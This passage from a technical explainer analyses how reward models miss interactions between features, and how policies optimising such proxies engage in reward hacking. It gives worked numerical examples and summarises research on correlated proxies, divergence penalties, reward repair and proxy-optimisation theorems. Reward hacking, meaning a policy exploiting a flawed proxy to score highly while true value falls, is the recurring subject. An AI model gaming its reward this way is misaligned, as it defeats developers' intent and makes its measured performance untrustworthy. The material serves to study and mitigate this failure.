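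The reward model's I should be compared with the human value, because zero is correct if people's preferences are also additive. Suppose labellers prefer focused answers with an emergency referral to focused answers without one 95% of the time, but have no preference between padded answers with and without one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds of choosing the first. The referral therefore adds ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 points to focused answers and 0 to padded ones, so the human value of I is about 2.9. An additive reward model fitted to equal numbers of both comparisons would predict that labellers choose the answer with the referral 72.5% of the time in each, and its I would be zero.

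The test needs many prompts. If each score contains independent noise of the same size, the standard error of I is twice that of the main effect of A estimated from the same four answers, so estimating I with the same precision takes four times as many prompts. Developers should also vary the wording, since a rewrite meant to add one feature may change others. They should look at different types of prompt separately, because a positive interaction in one type can cancel a negative one in another.

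Revel and colleagues rewrote some of the conversations in their dataset, mostly changing their tone. But their analysis gives each changed feature its own coefficient and has no term for two changes made together. Pathmanathan and Huang also treat padding, capitals, repetition and misspellings as separate perturbations. Both designs measure how sensitive a reward model is to individual features, but neither gives a value for I.

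### When one context dominates

One of the two interacting features is often the context, such as who is asking. Let a = +1 for a technical answer and −1 for a plain one, and let c = +1 for a clinician and −1 for a layperson. Suppose the true reward is R = a·c, so technical answers are better for clinicians and plain answers are better for laypeople. Clinicians ask 90% of the questions, and half of the answers to each group are technical.

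Since a is balanced and independent of c, R averages zero. Both a and R have a variance of 1, so their correlation is the average of a·R. Because a² = 1, this is the average of c:

0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The answer's style alone therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with the reward. The best additive fit is 0.8a, which explains 64% of the variance and has the wrong sign for every layperson. The correlation between c and R is zero, because c·a·c = a and a averages zero. Someone auditing only main effects would conclude that style matters a great deal and the reader doesn't matter at all.

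Noisy labels make a missing interaction term hard to notice. If labellers pick the worse answer 25% of the time, a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of the labels. A model that always prefers technical answers matches 75% of clinicians' labels and 25% of laypeople's, so it agrees with 70% overall if laypeople ask 10% of the questions. If they ask only 1%, its agreement rises to 74.5%. The half-point gap between the two models is then smaller than the standard error of a test with 1,000 comparisons, about 1.4 points.

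A reward model that can detect who is asking should be able to learn this interaction, because the main effect of a gives training a starting point. Even when laypeople ask only 1% of the questions, 10,000 comparisons include about 100 from laypeople, and about 75 of those favour the plain answer. A developer who checks that group has enough data to establish the reversal, but it is much harder to find if the group is one of thousands that might matter.

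### When the reward model can't see the context

More labels won't help if the reward model's input doesn't show who the reader is. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's preferences but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the labeller's identity, the instructions the labeller followed or a lapse of judgement.

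They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the probability that a labeller prefers an answer to another drawn at random from the set. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs and a reward model that can represent any scores.

The main idea of the proof is short. Let p(y, z) be the share of labellers who prefer answer y to answer z. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, which means that

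sum over z of p(y, z) = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda count of y multiplied by the number of answers. The right side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which preserves this ranking.)

The Borda count does not account for how strongly people feel. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while the low-income minority needs the information badly. Suppose 80% of students have high incomes, and including the information lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 point and raises each low-income student's by 10. Including it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80%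 of labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to penalise it.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of labellers are clinicians and 40% are laypeople, with these utilities:

| Answer | Clinicians | Laypeople | Average utility | Wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% + 60% = 120% |
| Plain | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 40% + 100% = 140% |
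| Plain with padding | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 40% + 0% = 40% |

The technical answer has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the plain answer has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the padded answer. Without the padded answer in the data, the technical answer would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

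Their experiment with real data used the same Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues audited. Labellers had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the instruction that applied to each pair. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often the reward models scored the harmful response higher.

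| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people's judgements depend on information missing from the model's input. With one version of the method, ranking responses by average score favoured the harmful response 32.1% of the time. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of each range reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

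This method can reveal that a hidden context matters, but it can't identify the context or recover the interaction. If laypeople and clinicians want opposite styles, both styles get a wide range of scores, so being cautious doesn't help choose the right one for a particular reader. The developer has to record who the reader is and give the reward model that information.

### Combinations that a language model already encodes

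The strongest reason to expect language reward models to capture interactions is that they are built on language models that have already been trained. Revel and colleagues describe a reward model as essentially a language model with a linear head. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the head computes a weighted sum of them, w·h. This sum is linear in h, but h can already contain combinations of features, so the score need not be additive in the features.

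The four-version test shows exactly what the head needs. Substituting w·h for r gives

I = w·d, where d = h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither)

If d is zero, the four lists of numbers form a parallelogram and no linear head can produce an interaction, but for any other d some linear head can.

In 2024, Samuel Marks looked for such combinations in the language model LLaMA-2-13B and described the results in the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He took statements about where cities are, some containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, even though there was no obvious reason for the model to compute this.

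The benchmark for this result is 75%, because a probe that detects whether at least one feature is present gets three of the four combinations right. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the XOR no longer beat that benchmark, so training seems to have created the information about the XOR. One commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would be enough to make d nonzero.

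Other tests gave weaker results. One commenter on the post tried a similar experiment with the sentiment of Amazon reviews and reported accuracy above 90% on the separate features but at most 75% on their XOR, stressing that the finding was preliminary. Another found that Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at training step 16,000. Language models probably encode many pairwise combinations of features, but a developer can't assume that they encode a particular one.

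*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of transformers trained on an arithmetic task, takes a successful linear probe to mean that a simple readout can access a quantity. People often object that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. This objection matters less for a reward model because its head is itself a simple readout, although training may not find the right weights.

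Training may favour single features even when the combination is available. *Compressed Computation* (2025) responds to Marks with a small network from which a linear readout can recover both a single feature and an XOR. The squares of the paper's weights sum to about 46 for the single feature and 267 for the XOR, so a standard penalty on large weights would be almost six times higher for the XOR. When both fit the training data, a regularised readout will therefore tend to use the single feature. A single feature and a combination fit almost equally well when a reward model is trained almost entirely on clinicians' questions, because "technical" and "right for this reader" then nearly coincide.

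Developers can find out which problem they have by computing d for the same four answers across many prompts before collecting any preferences. If d is consistently close to zero, the reward model will have to learn the combination during training, which usually adjusts the whole network as well as the head. If d is large but the trained model's I is still far below the human value, the pretrained model supplied the combination but training didn't use it. In that case, developers would do better to collect more comparisons from the rare context than to use a larger model.

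## How can a proxy correlate with the goal and still fail when optimised?

As the robot experiments showed, an accurate reward model can still fail once a policy trains on it. One possible cause is that the model overrates a combination of features that hardly ever occurs in the data. This error has little effect on the model's measured accuracy, but the policy may learn to produce that combination all the time.

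### A harmful pair in 1% of outputs

Suppose features x and y each occur independently in 10% of the reference policy's outputs, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The true reward is x + y − 3xy, so an output with one feature scores 1 and an output with both scores −1. The proxy is x + y, which omits the interaction term.

| Output | Share under the reference policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
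| Neither feature | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Only x | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Only y | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The two rewards agree exactly on 99% of outputs. If we draw two outputs at random and their true rewards differ, the proxy ranks them correctly 94% of the time. The covariance of the two rewards is 0.126 and their standard deviations are 0.424 and 0.401, so their correlation is 0.74. The correlation would be 1 without the 1% of outputs that contain both features.

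The pair has the highest proxy reward, so a policy that fully optimises the proxy always produces it. The average proxy reward then rises from 0.2 to 2, while the average true reward falls from 0.17 to −1.

Changing the weights on x and y would not help. We can rewrite the true reward as

0.03 + 0.7x + 0.7y − 3(x − 0.1)(y − 0.1)

Under the reference policy, the last term is uncorrelated with both x and y. The best additive fit therefore gives the two features equal positive weights, as the proxy does, and no sum of separate scores can have a correlation above 0.74 with the true reward. If the four kinds of output were equally common, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would be −0.43.

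A small sample may not reveal the problem. A developer who checks 100 of the reference policy's outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no pairs, and would then measure a correlation of exactly 1.

### Defining a correlated proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as given earlier, but only for such proxies. A proxy is hackable if some policy with the highest possible proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the example, x + y is 0.74-correlated and hackable.

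When a language model answers a single prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. In longer tasks, the correlation weights each state-action pair by the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition of reward hacking has to rule out rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, for example, but few people would call that hacking. The definition also needs a threshold, because a policy can be mediocre without exploiting anything. The reference policy's true reward is a natural threshold, since a developer whose trained policy falls below it would have done better not to train.

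Laidlaw and colleagues reject two earlier approaches as too strict. Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined unhackable proxies, but found that a proxy qualifies only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Other researchers require the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the gap can be arbitrarily large in states the reference policy rarely visits. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a self-driving car can raise the average speed by stopping forever on an on-ramp, which keeps the highway clear while the commutes of the cars behind it grow without limit.

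Learned rewards usually meet the new definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Good accuracy on existing data therefore guarantees that the proxy correlates with the true reward, but not that it is safe to optimise.

### How far the true reward can fall

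Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, both standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. We can split the proxy into a part along the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder:

Z̃ = rZ + E

Under the reference policy, E has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Averaging over a new policy π and rearranging gives

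average of Z = (average of Z̃ − average of E)/r

If the proxy rises while the true reward falls, E must account for more than the whole rise. To limit the average of E, note that it is zero under the reference policy, so under π it equals the sum of (π − π_ref)·E over all outputs, where π and π_ref are each output's probabilities under the two policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

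χ² = sum of (π − π_ref)²/π_ref = average under π of (π/π_ref) − 1

The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and large when π often produces outputs that are rare under the reference policy. Substituting the limit on E gives the bound, with both changes in standard deviations:

change in true reward ≥ (1/r)·(change in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))

For the policy that always produces the pair, χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The proxy rises by 1.8, or 4.24 standard deviations, so the bound is (4.24 − √(0.4525 × 99))/0.74, or about −3.3 standard deviations. The true reward falls by 1.17, or about 2.9 standard deviations, so the bound is only slightly pessimistic here.

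### What staying close gains and gives up

The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²). A proxy with a lower correlation r needs a larger penalty.

Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, the average of log(π/π_ref) under π. For the policy that always produces the pair, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the pair occurred in one output in 10,000 instead of one in 100, χ² would rise from 99 to 9,999, but the KL divergence would only double to 9.2. A KL penalty therefore discourages very rare outputs much less than a χ² penalty does.

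The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With the proxy x + y, this keeps the two features independent and raises the probability of each from 0.1 to some q. The average true reward is then 2q − 3q²:

| Frequency of each feature (q) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 10% (reference policy) | 0.17 |
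| 33% | 0.33 |
| 57% | 0.17 |
| 80% | −0.32 |
| 100% | −1 |

A strong KL penalty improves on the reference policy, while a weak one allows reward hacking. The best penalty strength gives a true reward of only 0.33.

The χ² penalty does better here because π/π_ref rises linearly with the proxy reward, so outputs with both features gain less relative to those with one. With λ set by the formula, the best policy's outputs always have at least one feature. About 87% have exactly one and 13% have both, which gives a true reward of 0.75.

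The ideal policy always includes exactly one feature and earns 1, but training with either penalty cannot produce it. The pair has the highest proxy reward, so under both penalties its probability grows by at least as large a factor as a single feature's, which limits the true reward to 0.89. The formula for λ also requires the developer to know r. A developer whose sample happened to contain no pairs would estimate r = 1, set λ to zero and get the policy that always produces the pair.

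Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards but the guarantee's bound never rises above zero. The bound also doesn't cover policies that do things the reference policy never does, so it offers no guarantee when searching for new behaviour.

The rise and fall of true reward in the table above is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in small simulated environments with randomly chosen pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

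One explanation for why optimising a proxy can eventually lower the true reward is geometric. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in the same space. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction initially raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one. The risk grows with the angle between the rewards and with the amount of optimisation.

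In the running example, the true reward rises and then falls across the policies with the highest proxy reward for each value of χ². As χ² grows from 0 to 4.5, outputs with neither feature disappear and the true reward rises from 0.17 to 0.8. After that, the proxy can rise only if outputs with both features replace outputs with one, and each replacement lowers that output's true reward from 1 to −1.

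### Penalties in four realistic environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in the traffic simulator and three other environments. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits political costs. In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In the fourth environment, the policy is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

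Each penalty had two versions in the three simulators. One compares the actions that the trained policy and the reference policy take in each state, as developers usually do for language models. The other compares the policies' occupancy measures, so it also penalises reaching unusual states. These measures are hard to compute directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and its output is used to estimate the ratio of the measures.

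The table shows the median true reward over five training runs with the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. The table gives the better result from two kinds of occupancy measure, one for states alone and one for states with actions.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
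| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in all four environments. Whether the penalty applied to actions or to occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or χ². In the glucose task, moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy improved the score by 24.5, and then switching to χ² added only 1.3. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty on actions alone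 fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a language model that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. KL gave the better result in the pandemic task, and most of the other differences are small. The clearest advantage of χ² was its reliability in the language-model task, where GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's answers with the reference model's. With the χ² penalty, the trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five runs. The range with the KL penalty was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

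These results also make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose its strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. This choice matters a great deal. In the traffic task, setting the χ² occupancy penalty to a quarter of its best strength gave a score of −54. The larger reward model is also an imperfect substitute for the true reward, and the researchers didn't train on it directly because enough optimisation could hack it too. None of these environments isolates a missing interaction. The pandemic proxy, for example, leaves out a negative term of the true reward entirely.

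### Preparing for the worst reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, they find the reward in this set that gives it the lowest score, and they train the policy to maximise that score.

The split from the earlier derivation also works in reverse, with the true reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. Only the part of the policy's shift that doesn't follow the proxy can affect this remainder, which gives a tighter bound:

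change in true reward ≥ r·(change in proxy) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − (change in proxy)²)

For the policy that always produces the pair, the bound is 0.74 × 4.24 − 0.673 × √(99 − 18), or −2.9 standard deviations, which equals the actual change. No reward with the same correlation, mean and variance would give this policy a lower score than x + y − 3xy does. A missing interaction can therefore be the worst possible error for a given correlation. Maximising the bound gives a policy that produces only one feature in 90% of outputs and both in 10%. Its true reward is 0.8, compared with 0.75 under the earlier penalty.

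In the same environments, Liu and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true rewards. They attribute part of the older method's weakness to undertraining the network that estimates π/π_ref, which let policies reach states that the reference policy never visits. Their own method still needs a value for r. For each environment, they tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

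A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This makes the worst-case reward easier to interpret, but it can hide a missing interaction. If the known features are only x and y, every reward in the set rises when a policy always produces both, so the method would treat that policy as safe. To account for the interaction, the developer would have to add xy to the list of features and allow it to have a negative weight. Liu and colleagues found that the weighted-sum version lost some of its advantage when they evaluated it with reward features it hadn't seen in training.

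### Repairing the proxy

The remedies so far limit how far the policy can exploit the proxy's error but don't correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead add a learned correction g to the proxy. Because g is itself a neural network, it can still represent interactions between features.

Each round starts by training a policy on the current version of the reward. People then compare its behaviour with the reference policy's, and the comparisons update g. In the running example, optimisation leads the first policy to always produce the pair, which was rare in the original data. As a result, 99% of these comparisons are between the pair and some other output, whereas only 2% would be if both outputs came from the reference policy. The correction needed is g = −3 for the pair and 0 for everything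 else, which is the missing interaction.

The loss for training g has three terms. The first is the standard preference loss. The second keeps g close to zero on comparisons that the original proxy ranks correctly. The third keeps g close to zero on the preferred behaviour in comparisons that the proxy ranks incorrectly, so the correction tends to lower the score of the bad behaviour instead of raising the score of the good one. This assumes that the proxy scores bad behaviour too highly. The last two terms fade over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

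Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every alternative they tested on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, and needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But the preferences came from a simulated Bradley–Terry model, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people. The method also requires training a policy that may exploit the proxy and observing what it does, which is riskier in a real setting such as a hospital than in a simulator.

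### Errors that do no harm

Some missing interactions don't need to be fixed. If the true reward were x + y + 3xy, the proxy x + y would still have the right optimum, as it does with AND.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the harm from a reward error also depends on the starting policy. They study policy gradient methods, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. When outputs share no features, each output's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes at the rate

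probability of the output × (its proxy reward − average proxy reward)

An output whose proxy reward is below the starting average therefore tends to lose probability, and the exact size of its reward rarely matters. An error on a very improbable output also has little effect at first, because the rate at which the output's probability changes is scaled by that probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable outputs, the policies trained on them stay close for a limited time. The maximum probability their proof allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof does not guarantee that the policies stay close over a long run.

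In the running example, the amount of protection depends on whether each output has its own logit. If each of the four outputs does, the logit for "only x" initially rises at 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072, and the logit for the pair at 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The policy therefore shifts mostly towards outputs with a single feature, and the true reward climbs to about 0.9 before the pair slowly takes over. If the policy instead has one logit for x and another for y, learning to include each feature also makes the pair more common, and the true reward never exceeds 0.33. Training a language model on one output also changes the probability of similar outputs, so language models probably get less protection than the policy in the first case.

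Some proxy errors help training. Training can stall for a very long time on outputs with a mediocre reward if the starting policy produces them more often than the best ones. Training on a proxy that scores those mediocre outputs too low can then raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Shang and colleagues also show that giving partial credit to partly correct answers can slow learning if the starting policy is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. This matters for additive rewards, which give partial credit automatically. If the task in the running example were AND, so that only the pair had any value, training on the proxy x + y would keep the policy for a while at single-feature outputs, which have no value.

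Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of comparisons they rank correctly, which treats all errors alike. Shang and colleagues adjusted this test to account for how much each wrong ranking would harm policy gradient training. The adjusted scores usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

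## When does omitting or wrongly combining a value do lasting harm?

Penalties limit how far a policy can exploit its proxy, but also how much it can improve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens without such limits, when an AI system keeps optimising a proxy that leaves out something people value.

### Values that the proxy leaves out

The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes. People want more of every attribute, so the true reward, or utility, increases with each one. A continuous cost function C also increases with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) is at most zero. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy includes fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. The AI system moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as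 high as possible.

In the paper's example, a company's true utility is the sum of four attributes of a recommendation system, namely ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, and the same happened with every other pair of attributes. For instance, if no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of the first two, a system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16, might pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), which totals 20. It ends near (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which totals 14.1.

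Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were any higher, lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, because higher values of any attribute require more resources. The system could use those resources to slightly increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the system would not have finished optimising.

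The proof depends on every attribute always using up some shared resource, but not on the true utility. If the system could keep an omitted attribute high without using any of the shared resource, optimisation would not favour lowering it.

### Whether other values can make up for the loss

Suppose two attributes, x and y, cannot fall below zero, their sum cannot exceed 10, and the proxy is x. A system that starts at (5, 5) and maximises the proxy ends at (10, 0).

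| State | If true utility is x + y | If true utility is xy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 21 |
| (9, 1) | 10 | 9 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

If optimising a proxy that omits y moves the attributes from x = y = 5 to x = 10 and y = 0, true utility is unchanged when it equals x + y but drops to zero when it equals xy. More generally, if true utility is x + y + kxy, it goes from 10 + 25k to 10, a loss of 25k. Omitting y therefore lowers true utility when the attributes are complements, as in the multiplicative utility form with a positive k. When they are substitutes, with k between −0.1 and 0, omitting y raises true utility.

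The harm depends on how well more x can compensate for less y. The product in the formula doesn't fully explain it, since logarithms turn the product into a sum whenever both attributes are positive. Another sum, √x + √y, falls from 4.47 to 3.16 in this example, so the final state is as good as (2.5, 2.5). Under xy, the final state is worse than even (0.1, 0.1), and no increasing transformation of xy can change that ranking. The omitted attribute is then like the emergency referral in the medical example, which nothing else in the answer can replace.

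### When the harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which any omission can do unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states (those with C(s) ≤ 0) with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that the lower bound on an omitted attribute is low enough.

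This can happen without any interaction. It is enough that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, that the utility gained per unit of cost never rises as an attribute grows and tends to zero, and that each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum. For example, let the true utility be −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, with x + y again at most 10 and x as the proxy. The state (5, 5) is worth about −0.01. If y cannot fall below 0, the system ends at (10, 0), worth about −1. If y can fall to −5, the system ends at (15, −5), worth about −148.

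Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that the harm depends on how low the floors are. In his example, the true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, both floors are zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Compactness holds, and the system ends near (4.25, 0), where the true utility is about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the utility is 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4.

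His second objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every state with C(s) ≤ 0 has at least that much utility, and the set of these states is unbounded because the condition ignores the floors. Neth replaces x + y in his example with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states in the same order, so optimising x from (3, 3) still lowers utility, but compactness no longer holds.

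He proposes two other conditions, each of which relies on the theorem that omitted attributes end at their floors:

- Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its floor. It guarantees that optimising the proxy doesn't lead to the best feasible state.
- Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. It guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

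Here is how they apply when the proxy is x and x + y is at most 10:

| True utility | Start | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | True utility, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | (5, 5) | Fails | Fails | 10 to 10 |
| √x + √y | (2, 2) | Holds | Fails | 2.83 to 3.16 |
| √x + √y | (5, 5) | Holds | Holds | 4.47 to 3.16 |
| xy | (5, 5) | Holds | Holds | 25 to 0 |

With xy, Actual Balance holds for any start where both attributes are positive. The condition depends only on how the true utility ranks states, so changing the utility's scale does not affect it.

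Actual Balance nearly assumes its own conclusion, since it requires the states where optimisation ends to be worse than the start. But designers can still use it to ask, for each unmeasured value, whether any achievable amount of the measured values could make up for losing it entirely.

In the second row of the table, optimising the proxy improves on the starting state by 0.33 but falls 1.31 short of the best feasible state, so the choice of baseline matters. Neth calls this shortfall the ideal proxy loss, and argues that finding and optimising the true utility is worthwhile only if the utility lost in doing so is no greater than the shortfall.

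### Before optimisation finishes

These guarantees concern the final state. As Neth points out, they don't determine how quickly things get worse or whether things improve first. If true utility is xy, a system that starts at (2, 8) and shifts resources from y to x raises true utility from 16 to 25 before reducing it to zero, while one that starts at (8, 2) lowers it immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a local guarantee using the sensitivity of each attribute, which is the utility gained per unit of cost:

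sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ)

If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. This assumes diminishing returns and an efficient system that lowers omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. The designer can keep updating the proxy as the sensitivities change. If the system can also hold all other attributes constant, a proxy that always contains the most and least sensitive attributes eventually leads to the best feasible state.

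An interaction makes it harder to know when to update the proxy. With a true utility of xy and a cost of x + y, the sensitivity of x is y. At (2, 8) the sensitivities are 8 for x and 2 for y, so x is a good proxy until the sensitivities become equal at (5, 5). A designer who measures only x can't tell when this will happen, because the value of another unit of x depends on y. If utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, the sensitivity of x depends only on x, but the designer still has to compare it with the sensitivity of y.

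Neth objects that measuring sensitivities requires measuring the true utility, and designers use proxies because they can't measure it. He suggests stopping when outcomes start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even the direction can be hard to determine if the effects are delayed or something else is also changing the outcome.

### The right values in the wrong formula

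Neth's results cover proxies that leave out attributes, but he notes that a proxy can also include the right attributes and combine them too simply. Suppose the true utility is xy, the proxy is x + y, and limited resources require x + 1.1y ≤ 10. Each unit of y takes 10% more resources than a unit of x, which is enough to make the proxy highest at (10, 0), where there is no y and the true utility is zero. Splitting the resources equally gives about (5, 4.55), where the true utility is about 22.7.

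The plain sum fails because it stays the same when a unit of x replaces a unit of y, however little y is left. Adding scores can still work. If the proxy were √x + √y, the system would end near (5.24, 4.33), also worth about 22.7.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this kind of proxy in general in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that strictly increases with every attribute in the true utility. It can differ from the true utility only in how it trades attributes against each other. For a value η below the highest possible true utility, they call a proxy η-catastrophic if the average true utility ends up at or below η as optimisation becomes stronger, whatever the optimisation method and the initial probabilities of different states.

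Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. It assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded and that the true utility is continuous and strictly increasing over all real values of the attributes. Under these assumptions, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

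One direction of the proof is straightforward. The state with the highest proxy score must be on the frontier, since otherwise some feasible state would have more of one attribute and no less of the others, and would score higher. For the other direction, choose any frontier state s* and consider the score

V(s) = the smallest of the differences sᵢ − s*ᵢ

V is zero at s*. Any other feasible state has less of some attribute than s*, so V is negative there, and optimising V leads to s*. V isn't quite strictly increasing, because raising one attribute may not change the smallest difference, but Cross and colleagues construct a slightly curved version that is strictly increasing.

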